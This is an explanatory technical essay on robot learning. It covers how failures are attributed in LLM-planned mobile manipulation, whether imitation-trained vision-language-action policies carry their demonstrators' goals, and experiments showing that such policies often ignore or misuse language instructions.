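In a long task, one mistake often causes several others, so an engineer needs a rule for deciding which one to treat as the cause of the failure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*. They ran a simulated household robot on 20 tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark, each with 2 to 15 subtasks. A language model, Kimi K3, planned the task and passed short instructions to a VLA. The VLA had completed 80% of single-skill tasks, but the whole system completed only 19 of 100 long ones.

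For each of the 81 failures, the reviewers examined the video, the planner's history and the simulator's record of object positions. They disregarded any error that the robot corrected, usually within its next three attempts at replanning. They then attributed the failure to the earliest remaining error that prevented success. If the robot never grasps a bowl but still makes the motion of putting it down, the failure counts as a grasping error. If a second grasp succeeds but the robot then puts the bowl in the wrong place, the failure counts as a placement error.

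By this rule, 17 failures (21.0%) began in task planning, such as choosing the wrong object or losing track of which steps were complete. Another 21 (25.9%) began in navigation and base positioning. In these, the robot typically reached the right counter but stopped where its arm could not perform the task. The other 43 (53.1%) began in manipulation.

To check the labels, three reviewers independently classified 30 randomly chosen failures, and all three agreed on 26. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86. People can evidently apply the rule consistently, at least when they have a simulator's record to consult, but they could still agree on the wrong cause.

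The repairs provide a better check. Wang and colleagues left the VLA unchanged, added four kinds of help one after another, and reran the same episodes. Help with positioning the base rescued 15 episodes, 11 of which had failed in navigation or base positioning and none in planning. Fine corrections to the gripper's position rescued 10, 9 of which had failed in manipulation. Across all four kinds of help, 29 of 40 rescues were in the category the help was meant for, and overall success rose to 47%. The labels were therefore useful for choosing a repair, although Wang and colleagues warn against treating the match as a one-to-one causal breakdown.

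Other researchers assign failures to modules differently. *NovaPlan* (2026) attributes a failure to the first stage whose output the next stage can't reliably use, so if a distorted depth estimate ruins object tracking, the failure counts as a depth estimation error. *UniManip* (2026) classifies a failure as a "motion error" when the base stops slightly too far away for the arm, whereas Wang and colleagues would blame base positioning. When two parts depend on each other, the label is partly a convention. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about grasping and the planning that follows. For example, a robot may hold a hammer firmly by the head and then be unable to hit anything with it.

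### What the messages leave open

Testing each part alone can miss errors that arise between parts. If every subtask succeeded 80% of the time independently of the others, a task with five subtasks would succeed 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. Wang and colleagues did this calculation for all 20 tasks and got an average of 41.0%, more than twice the 19% they observed. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the robot often finished one subtask in a state from which it could not do the next.

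A sensible plan can also be based on a perception error. When Sim and colleagues gave a Toyota service robot ten commands, all ten plans were valid, but the robot completed only six tasks. In one failure, the detector found no bottle of green tea under the room's lighting, and the log recorded the empty result. A confident mistake would be harder to find. If the detector labeled a bottle of cola as green tea, all the later messages would be consistent with that label, and the engineer would have to check it against the picture.

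The planner has the same problem, since it usually receives only what the other parts report. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) send the planner a short status message after each skill. They warn that without these messages, the language model may invent a plausible but wrong cause for a failure. An engineer therefore has reason to be wary of a planner's own account of what went wrong.

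The most serious objection to the contrast with VLAs is that a language-model planner is itself an opaque network. Lima and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to plan for two robots and found that its behaviour varied between runs and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Sometimes it explained how to do a feasible task without calling a skill. A reader of the log can trace this failure to o3, but cannot tell whether o3 misunderstood the command, misjudged the situation or treated the command as a request for an explanation.

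Because the messages are readable, an engineer can still replace one part, keep the others unchanged and rerun the task. Ahn and colleagues replaced PaLM with another language model, FLAN, and kept the same skills. Valid plans fell from 84% to 70% and completed tasks from 74% to 61%. Sim and colleagues split planning between a classifier, which sorts each command into a category, and a generator, which writes the actions. To test the generator alone, they supplied the correct category by hand and tried three language models on the same 100 commands. The success rates of the resulting plans were 33%, 54% and 88%. An engineer can investigate a single failure in the same way, by typing in the correct label or plan and checking whether the robot then succeeds.

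Giving the same planner better information can narrow the cause further. In nine of the failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, the system chose the wrong place or container for an object. After they added summaries of demonstrations, a memory of earlier images and the two physical corrections, this error no longer caused any failures. Kimi K3 probably lacked information about the task, since a planner with a fixed preference for the wrong container should have kept choosing it.

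Modularity thus lets an engineer locate an error, but it does not reveal the planner's goals. In TiPToP, anyone can read the formula the robot will act on and correct it before the arm moves. But Gemini writes a new formula for each instruction, and the system contains no record of how Gemini chooses each one. If Gemini keeps choosing badly, the engineer has to investigate it in the same way as a VLA.

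## Whose goals a policy trained by imitation carries

TiPToP gets its target from a formula that an engineer can read and edit. A VLA has no such formula, so any target it has must come from the instruction and from what the network learned from recordings of people controlling robot arms. Those people had purposes, such as getting a cup into the sink and perhaps also keeping clear of a wine glass. Whether a network that copies their movements also acquires their purposes depends on what the recordings contain and what the training loss rewards.

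### What a demonstration passes on

A recording contains images, an instruction and movements. It shows the operator's intention only as far as the instruction states it. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) describes recorded actions as the person's own policy altered by the biases of the control device. A policy trained to imitate those actions will learn a detour caused by an awkward joystick as readily as one the operator made to avoid hitting a glass.

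Training then pools many operators. The same view can have several valid actions in the data, according to Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, because experts differ in style, because the choices are equally good, or because something that influenced the expert is missing from the observation. Let $w_k(o)$ be the share of moments with observation $o$ that come from operator $k$, and let $\pi_k$ be that operator's way of acting. The data then follow

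$$p_D(a\mid o)=\sum_k w_k(o)\,\pi_k(a\mid o).$$

With unlimited data, the cloning loss is lowest when the policy matches this mixture. Suppose the instruction is "clear the table", and Anna always puts cups in the sink while Ben puts them in the cupboard. If each recorded half of the data, a policy that minimizes this loss takes a given cup to the sink half the time, even though neither of them wanted cups in both places.

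Real datasets contain such splits. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, *IMLE Policy* (2025) reports that demonstrations divide evenly between pushing left and pushing right when the arm starts at the top centre of the T. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) attributes such splits to operators' differing preferences and warns that ordinary behaviour cloning often averages them.

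A policy that samples from the mixture avoids the average but may not stick to one operator's plan. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well each action of a diffusion policy could be predicted from the one before. Diffusion policies generate movements by removing noise, much as flow matching does. By their measure, the link between successive actions was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations, even though the policies received a long history of observations. Such a policy could start on Anna's plan and continue with Ben's, although the camera images will often show which plan is under way.

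This ambiguity may matter less in simulation. Datres and colleagues found little of it in standard robotic simulation benchmarks, where policies that predict a single movement remain competitive. Policies trained by imitation on such data are more likely to be limited by too little variety than by conflicting habits.

With little variety, a clone can reproduce a purposeful movement without anything resembling the purpose. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. They then put the cup between the trained positions and scored each new movement by

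$$S=1-\frac{\text{distance to the closest training movement}}{\text{distance between the two closest training movements}}.$$

A score of 1 means exact replay, and 0.5 means a movement halfway between two recorded ones. The policy nearly always replayed a recorded movement. When the researchers showed it pictures of a cat or a dog, it still produced a movement close to one in its training set, which a person had recorded while reaching for a cup.

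In experiments by He and colleagues, a lookup table of recorded movements performed about as well as a diffusion policy on relatively small datasets. They limit their claim to datasets of that size and allow that far more data might produce real generalisation. Their policy also had a single task and no pretrained language model, so while the result shows that behaviour cloning can yield a lookup table, it doesn't show that a VLA is one.

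### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning gives some reason to hope that a policy trained by imitation represents the goals of the operators who demonstrated the tasks. Its methods look for a reward function that observed behaviour maximises. Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. If they are right, a network might fit many varied demonstrations most compactly by representing what the operators were trying to achieve.

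*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports earlier work showing that behaviour cloning implicitly maximises some reward, up to an approximation. It adds that this reward can be evaluated only at points seen in the demonstrations, and only approximately even there. The implied reward therefore can't tell an engineer what the robot will pursue in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Methods that recover a more useful reward need assumptions about the demonstrator. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) lists the common ones, which are that the expert acts optimally or that it chooses better actions more often according to one of two specific probabilistic rules. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so someone has already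 specified what a goal could depend on. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

Even so, several rewards usually fit the demonstrations. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and two truly different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal in the environment where the expert was observed. If the soup is always on the left, "fetch the soup" and "fetch whatever is on the left" fit the demonstrations equally well.

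Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward can be recovered up to a constant under two conditions. The expert must randomise in a particular way, and the data must show the expert pursuing the same reward either with two different discount factors (which set how much later rewards count) or in sufficiently different environments. A robotics team could try to vary the environment by moving the soup around and continuing to ask for it. But Anna and Ben's data would still not meet the second condition, because they were pursuing different rewards.

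Successfully inferring a reward from the demonstrations would show what the operators were aiming for, but behaviour cloning does not run an algorithm that does this. The network may have learned to represent the operators' reward because that was an efficient way to fit the data, or it may have found a simpler way to do so.

### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described how a clone can pick up something cheaper. They imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the road with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the first learns to brake only when the brake light is on. On the road it drives badly, because the light comes on only after something has pressed the brake.

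The network treats an effect of the driver's action as its cause, though a passenger might conclude that the car does not care about pedestrians. The cause and the effect almost always occur together in the recordings, so a network that relies on the wrong one has nearly the same loss.

de Haan and colleagues produced the effect in several simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the input. In the video game Pong, they printed it as a small symbol on the screen. The policy with the symbol predicted held-out expert moves better than the policy without it, but earned lower rewards when it played. They also cite a driving experiment in which a network that saw the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

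Their remedy needs information from outside the recordings. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden, which gives many candidate policies. They then either ask the expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagree or run the candidates and compare their rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that this remedy was originally demonstrated in simplified environments with a deliberately added distraction, and it tackles a common case that arises naturally, in which a policy copies its own last action. In later tests by Torne and colleagues, older regression-based policies relied too much on past actions, while newer diffusion policies relied on them too little.

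### Grounded policies and lookup policies

In a VLA, the instruction itself can act like the brake light. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, compare two idealised policies. The first is grounded:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a\mid o,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid g(o,r(\ell))\big).$$

Here $r(\ell)$ is what the instruction refers to, such as the soup, and $g$ finds it in the current scene. If the soup moves, the output of $g$ changes and so does the action. The other policy is a lookup:

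$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a\mid o,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid k(\ell)\big),\qquad k(\ell)=\arg\min_j d\big(f(\ell),f(\ell_j)\big).$$

The policy turns the instruction into a vector $f(\ell)$, finds the training instruction $\ell_j$ whose vector is nearest, and performs the movement paired with it, without using the scene $o$.

Suppose that in all 50 demonstrations of "pick up the soup", the soup stands at the front left. Finding the soup and reaching for it gives the same movements as reaching to the front left whenever this sentence appears. Flow matching does not separate the two. In the notation used earlier for π0, the prediction with the lowest loss is an average over the recorded movements that fit the inputs. If the key $k(\ell)$ nearly determines the movement, then

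$$\mathbb{E}[A-\epsilon\mid A^\tau,\tau,o,\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[A-\epsilon\mid A^\tau,\tau,k(\ell)].$$

A network that uses the scene to find the target therefore gains almost nothing over one that does not. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because they repeat the coincidence. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of LIBERO demonstrations used in training from 25% to 100%, success on tasks with swapped objects or new targets stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks.

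Telling the policies apart requires changing the scene or the instruction so that a different action is correct, which Chen and colleagues call a counterfactual change. A nuisance change, such as a paraphrase or a new colour, leaves the old action valid, so a lookup policy can still pass. The table shows π0.5's success rates in percent on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that adds both kinds of change to LIBERO.

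| Suite | Original | Reworded | New appearance | Positions swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

The last column needed a correction because LIBERO-PRO's released code gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the new one, which would make any policy appear to ignore language. Chen and colleagues fixed this and also wrote a script with access to every object's position, which succeeded in 90 of 100 trials on the new tasks in the Object suite. The arm's low score there therefore does not mean that the tasks were impossible.

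### What the robot does instead

Success rates do not show what the robot did when it failed, so Chen and colleagues ran 381 trials with targeted changes and had an annotator compare each video with the original task, the requested task and the other demonstrated tasks. π0.5 followed familiar behaviour in 69% of the trials: in 52% it repeated the original task, in 15% it switched to another demonstrated task, and in a few it combined parts of several. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. A second annotator labelled 117 of the videos, and the two agreed on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of them. GR00T-N1.7, a VLA with a different architecture, followed familiar behaviour about as often (73%) but moved incoherently more often (13%).

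The switches to other tasks are the most informative. Fang and colleagues' soup-fetching policies largely ignored the instruction and followed the scene. In LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, the instruction did have an effect, but changing it often made π0.5 perform a different task from its training that nobody had requested. This happened in 21 of 30 trials when Chen and colleagues changed several parts of the instruction at once.

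The routine is also more flexible than a recorded movement. In nine trials with the original instruction, the researchers swapped the named object with another one and then moved that other object 10 cm. Each time, the arm went to the wrong object and followed it to its shifted position, which a replay of fixed coordinates would have missed. The arm was using its cameras to guide the movement, and it reached for whatever stood roughly where the named object used to be. The trials don't show whether the network was aiming for that place or had come to misperceive anything standing there as the named object.

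### Looking for the selected task inside the network

If the instruction selects a routine, the selection should be detectable in what the backbone passes to the action expert. In an attention layer, each token produces a key vector and a value vector. The key determines how much weight other tokens give that token, and the value is what they receive from it. π0.5 stores the keys and values of the image and instruction tokens in a cache, which the action expert uses as it generates a movement.

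Chen and colleagues examined 45 LIBERO-Goal trials in which the robot received an altered instruction and performed another demonstrated task. For each trial, they kept the picture fixed, computed the cache for the altered instruction and for each of the ten training instructions, and checked which training instruction's cache was closest to that of the altered instruction. The closest cache matched the task the robot had performed in 34 of the 45 trials. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials. The cache therefore contains information beyond word overlap about which task the robot will perform.

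They then used activation injection to test whether the cache influences the movement. In the Object suite, they used all 50 ordered pairs of tasks in which the second task's object was also present in the first task's scene. While the robot worked on the first task, they replaced its cache at every control step with one computed from the second task's instruction and opening picture. The arm ended nearer the second task's object in 109 of 200 injection trials, compared with none of 200 control trials. The robot completed neither task in any injection trial, but it completed the original task in every control trial.

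The missing completions are hard to interpret because the injected cache contained a frozen picture of another scene. Without a live view, the arm could hardly have adjusted a grasp. The picture also showed where objects were in the second task, so the arm may have been heading for a location rather than pursuing that task's goal. A smaller test avoided this confound by keeping the picture the same and changing only the instruction used to produce the cache. The predicted movement shifted more towards demonstrations of the substituted task than towards those of other tasks (a cosine similarity of 0.44 against 0.18, where 1 means the same direction). This test covered one burst of predicted movement, not a whole task.

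### Demonstrations that make the scene matter

If the lookup survives because each sentence always goes with the same movement, the data can be changed so that it no longer does. Chen and colleagues call their method Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT). In simulation, they mirror or shift the objects in a demonstration, transform the path of the gripper to match, replay it and keep the result if the task succeeds. The original $(o,\ell,a)$ and its counterpart $(o',\ell,a')$ share an instruction but need different movements. ECT trains on both in the same update:

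$$L_{\text{ECT}}=L(o,\ell,a)+L(o',\ell,a').$$

Each term is the ordinary imitation loss. In a comparison with matched training, π0.5's average success with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%, and its success on new tasks from 21% to 28%. Most of the gain with swapped positions came from the added data rather than the pairing.

A test on a real UR5e arm compared two policies, each trained on 400 demonstrations. The standard policy learned from 100 demonstrations for each of four objects, all in one layout. The ECT policy learned from 25 per object in each of four layouts. When the objects and the box were in positions not used in any training layout, the standard policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the ECT policy in 35. In the original layout, the standard policy succeeded in 40 trials and the ECT policy in 37, so spreading the demonstrations across layouts reduced success there only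 slightly.

The first version of the method for the Object suite mirrored scenes from front to back, and success on the unchanged tasks fell from 94% to 24%. This mirroring changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the policy had to produce two different movements for the same instruction with little visual evidence about which was right. Left-right mirroring kept success at 93%. *CAST* (2025) instead adds different instructions and movements for the same observation, so that the policy cannot rely on the scene alone.

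### Is a familiar task a goal?

What π0.5 retrieves before ECT does well on redirection, one of the three tests for a separable goal. Changing the instruction can switch the robot to a different task, and replacing the cache can send the arm towards a different object. But redirection through the cache failed in all four trials for 21 of the 50 task pairs.

The robot remains competent when the new instruction leads to another task from the demonstrations, because it then usually behaves much as it did in them. The cache experiment is weaker evidence about competence because the policy no longer had a live view.

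The retrieved task transfers poorly. The arm can follow an object that has moved 10 cm, but if two objects trade places, it often goes to the wrong one. The policy is more accurately described as selecting one of its rehearsed routines, each of which can make small visual corrections. Calling the retrieved task a goal would lead an engineer to expect "pick up the soup" to work wherever the soup is.

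ECT seems to improve transfer without making the policy easier to redirect. On recorded frames from the UR5e, Chen and colleagues replaced only the instruction's part of the cache. This retargeted the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, both for a standard policy and for two policies trained on ECT data. Replacing only the visual part retargeted it in about a fifth. The instruction already strongly influenced the standard policy, but the policy struggled to act on it in a new layout.

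For an engineer repairing the policy, the question about the selector is therefore a question about data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that when imitation fails, engineers check data coverage, history or chunk length, training choices, and differences between training and deployment. It does not list the policy's goals. In the lookup case, a diagnosis of "wrong goal" is useful only if it leads the engineer to ask which distinctions the network had to make to reproduce the demonstrations.

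The distinctions a policy learns from demonstrations may not match those the operators had in mind. Every instruction in LIBERO-Spatial names the same black bowl, and the operators presumably meant to pick up the bowl. When the instruction named a new destination, π0.5 still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 trials before ECT, which varied where objects stood, but in only 3 of 30 afterward. When the instruction named a different object, it still picked up the bowl after ECT, because no demonstration in that suite had required it to use the word for the object.

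## The language instruction as the goal input

A VLA may not need a goal inside its network, because the user supplies one with every command. On this view, the instruction serves the same purpose as the logical formula in TiPToP. Anyone can read it without searching the activations, and an engineer can easily change it. RT-2 provides some support, since its robot moved objects to numbers and icons that the robot data never mentioned. But the instruction is only one of the network's inputs, and training may do little to make the network use it.

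### How much a sentence can add

Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The entropy $H(\ell\mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the image is known. The conditional mutual information $I(a;\ell\mid v)$ measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action once the image is known. It can be written in two ways:

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid a,v).$$

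The last term cannot be negative, so $I(a;\ell\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$. If the scene nearly determines the instruction, the instruction can add almost nothing.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, connect this bound to the training loss. The lowest loss that behaviour cloning can reach is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ for a policy that uses both inputs and $H(a\mid v)$ for one that sees only the image. Therefore

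$$L_{\text{image only}}\le L_{\text{both}}+H(\ell\mid v).$$

Suppose a scene contains soup and ketchup, and 99 of 100 demonstrations ask for the soup. Then

$$H(\ell\mid v)=0.99\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.99}+0.01\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.01}\approx 0.08\text{ bits}.$$

A policy that ignores the instruction loses at most 0.08 bits per prediction, even though it will bring soup nearly every time someone asks for ketchup. If half the demonstrations ask for each object, the limit rises to 1 bit. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten equally common tasks share one scene, the limit is $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits at the start of a task.

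The limit falls as the robot moves, because once the arm in a demonstration is halfway to the ketchup, the image shows where it is going. Xu and colleagues point out that each demonstration has many frames but only one instruction, and that frames from demonstrations with different instructions rarely look alike. If the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal were indistinguishable for only the first 15 of 150 frames, the limit averaged over all frames would be about 0.33 bits.

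The bound shows that a policy can take a vision shortcut, which means inferring the task from the scene and largely ignoring the instruction. Training may not produce such a policy, though, because a network can learn to use the instruction even when doing so reduces the loss only slightly, particularly if its backbone already encodes the meaning of the words.

### Policies that never see an instruction

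*LangForce* describes three experiments testing how well policies trained without instructions can perform from the image alone. On 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, such a policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one trained with instructions. On LIBERO-Object, the policy without instructions did slightly better (99.6% against 98.8%). On LIBERO-Goal, it scored 9.8%, much like OpenVLA-OFT without instructions, while the policy with instructions scored 97.4%.

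The third experiment used BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two collections of more varied robot recordings. The training loss was about 60% higher without instructions (0.13) than with them (0.08), so the instructions helped predict the actions, although *LangForce* calls the two values comparable. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks quite different from the recordings. An ordinary policy of the same type, trained on the same data, succeeded 55.2% of the time. With this data, the ordinary policy evidently learned more than just the vision shortcut.

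By contrast, Fang and colleagues removed the instructions only at test time. Across the four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials and π0.5 in 51.7%, but π0 fell from 94.2% to 18.5%. All three had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the same benchmark can produce policies that differ greatly in how much they need the instruction. (An empty instruction is also unfamiliar, which may itself have disrupted π0.)

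### Asking for a different object

A policy that fails without an instruction may still do the wrong thing when given a new one. The trials in which OpenVLA-OFT kept delivering the old object come from LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues' set of 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. Other tasks in the set require several steps or use objects absent from fine-tuning. On average, π0 completed the requested task in 9.6% of trials and the scene's old task in 45.0%. The figures were 13.2% and 60.9% for π0.5, and 0.4% and 78.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

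These tasks vary in difficulty, so missing skills probably account for some of the failures. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, used a narrower test called target replacement. In the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, they changed only the name of the object to pick up in the instruction, for instance from ketchup to milk. The starting scene, the kind of movement and the destination stayed the same. Every requested object was visible and reachable, and the policies had seen it in training.

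They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. A world-action model learns to predict future images as well as actions. For each trial, they recorded which object the arm clearly went for and whether it completed the task. They also tested the two VLAs on real robots in six scenes. The table shows the results in percent.

| Policy | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
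|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

In simulation, when π0.5 went for the requested object, it completed the task nearly 90% of the time. Its main problem was therefore choosing the right object, at least among the objects it sometimes chose correctly. The world-action models did no better than the VLAs, so learning to predict images does not by itself make a policy follow instructions.

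### Words that change the movement but not the target

The instruction does affect what these policies do. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with random sentences, built from templates such as "Please {verb} the {adj} {noun1} carefully", and measured how often each policy still completed the original task. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, so it still delivered the right object in most trials even though nothing in the sentence identified it. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene does not identify the task, π0.5 fell from 98.0% to 11.7%, and the other three policies fell to between 4.0% and 12.0%.

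Replacing only nouns had less effect. π0.5 still scored 96.6% on LIBERO-Object and 81.5% on LIBERO-Goal. These scores are hard to interpret because the published list of replaceable nouns includes "basket" but not "ketchup", "milk" or "stove", so some altered instructions still named the right object or destination.

To test whether a new instruction changes the planned movement, Jiang and colleagues decoded an action from each intermediate layer, using the policy's own output stage. They kept the images and starting noise fixed and measured how far the decoded action was from the one for the original instruction. Random sentences generally caused the largest changes, followed by the names of other objects in the scene, then the names of absent objects. The test covered one successful run per policy. It measured only the size of the change, so it cannot show whether the arm's planned movement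 shifted towards the requested object.

Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 recovered the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. This rules out the explanation that the network loses the object's name in its layers, but it shows little else, because the probes read activations at the instruction's own tokens.

Jiang and colleagues then estimated how much each input contributes to the action. They weighted what each token passes to the action expert by the attention it receives, and added this up over all layers. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 26–28% on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot and only 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. A small share can still matter, since random sentences lowered π0.5's success on RoboTwin's standard tasks from 72.8% to 48.9%.

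Fine-tuning also changed how the network represents the instruction. Jiang and colleagues split the instruction's activations into 12 components shared by π0.5 before and after fine-tuning. For each one, they calculated how much of its variation the scene explains beyond what the requested object explains:

$$U_{\text{scene}}=R^2_{\text{scene+object}}-R^2_{\text{object}}.$$

They calculated $U_{\text{object}}$ in the corresponding way. In every layer they examined from the second onward, fine-tuning raised $U_{\text{scene}}$ and lowered $U_{\text{object}}$ for all 12 components. One would expect this if the network had learned to treat the scene as the better guide to the task. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the shift causes the failures.

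### When the instruction overrides the image

A policy can also fail because it relies too much on the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. π0.5 closed on the requested object in 42 of 200 trials and at its old position in 121. The other five VLAs closed at the old position in 796 of 800 trials.

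This could still be a vision shortcut, since the old place was also where the scene's usual task began. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene unchanged and requested a different object, which had stood elsewhere in its own demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always went to the place where the scene's usual task began, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 trials. Physical Intelligence's three policies (π0, π0-FAST and π0.5) mostly went to where the requested object had stood during training. π0.5 did this in 157 of 200 trials and went to the requested object itself in only 2.

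Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut. The instruction did redirect the arm, but to a remembered place, much as in Chen and colleagues' lookup policy.

The two papers report conflicting results for π0.5. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, it went for the scene's original object in 86.5% of trials, but in Zhang and colleagues' test it went to that object's place in only 18%. The choice of trials may explain part of the difference. In LIBERO-Object, the requested object always stands in one of two places during training. Zhang and colleagues used five pairs of scenes and requests in which the two shortcuts lead to different places. Jiang and colleagues used every pair, and in some of these both shortcuts probably led to the original object. But this can't explain the whole difference, because π0.5 almost never went for a third object in Jiang and colleagues' trials.

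Zhang and colleagues also examined attention from the words for an object to the image. In π0.5, this attention followed an object when they moved it, and attention to the object averaged 6.4 times the level for the image as a whole. Jiang and colleagues had earlier shown an example in which attention stayed on the original object after the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. BBQ sauce may be a poor example, since Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 barely distinguishes it by name, unlike soup or butter.

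To find out whether π0.5 uses this information, Zhang and colleagues blocked each of two routes from the instruction to the movement. In one route, information passes from the instruction to the image tokens and then to the action expert. In the other, it passes directly from the instruction to the action expert. With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials, not counting cases in which the object had landed on another task's practised place. Blocking the route through the image tokens reduced this count to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

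The same instruction therefore affects π0.5 in two ways. Through the image, it directs the arm to the named object, but through the direct route it tends to send the arm to where the object used to be. In the original scenes, both effects send the arm to the same place, and π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials when the direct route was blocked.

This explains why strengthening the whole instruction can backfire. Fang and colleagues had proposed counterfactual action guidance, which computes an action with the instruction and another without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

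$$a=a_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}),\qquad \omega>1.$$

On their own benchmark, the version that needs no extra training raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. When Zhang and colleagues tested it with the objects moved, the arm reached the soup in 5 of 50 trials instead of 21. The arm mostly closed on the butter, which was where the soup had been.

Their own method adjusts the two routes separately. Let $u$ be the direction that π0.5's action expert predicts at a step of flow matching. Let $u_{-\text{name}}$ be the prediction when the main camera's image tokens cannot read the object names, and $u_{-\text{direct}}$ the prediction when the action expert cannot read the instruction directly. The arm then uses

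$$\tilde u=u+5\,(u-u_{-\text{name}})-(u-u_{-\text{direct}}).$$

On LIBERO-Object with swapped positions, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% without any training. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The gain shows that π0.5 already had some unused ability to find and handle moved objects. When Zhang and colleagues changed the request instead of the positions, success across three suites rose only from 29.6% to 34.3%.

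Fine-tuning on narrow data explains much of this behaviour, but not all of it, because it lets the policy rely on the scene or on an object's usual place. In PaliGemma, the backbone that π0 and π0.5 share, attention from an object's name follows the object when it moves. π0 had already lost this ability before LIBERO fine-tuning, while π0.5 kept it. An engineer who improves only the fine-tuning data might therefore start with a policy that has already lost much of its ability to connect names with objects.

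### Separating possible actions from the request

Several research groups have tried to build the separation into the policy. Bayes' rule provides a template:

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)=\frac{p(a\mid v)\;p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}.$$

The prior $p(a\mid v)$ represents what a robot is likely to do in this scene, and the likelihood $p(\ell\mid a,v)$ represents how well an action fits the instruction. Suppose the prior is 0.9 for reaching for the soup and 0.1 for reaching for the ketchup. If the user asks for ketchup, the likelihood of that request is 0.01 for the soup movement and 0.95 for the ketchup movement. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 0.009 for the soup and 0.095 for the ketchup, so the policy reaches for the ketchup with a probability of about 91%.

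The instruction loses its influence if either the likelihood or the prior is poor. If the network has learned the same likelihood for both movements, the policy follows the prior and reaches for the soup 90% of the time. If the prior probability of reaching for the ketchup is only 0.001, the policy reaches for it about 9% of the time, even with a good likelihood.

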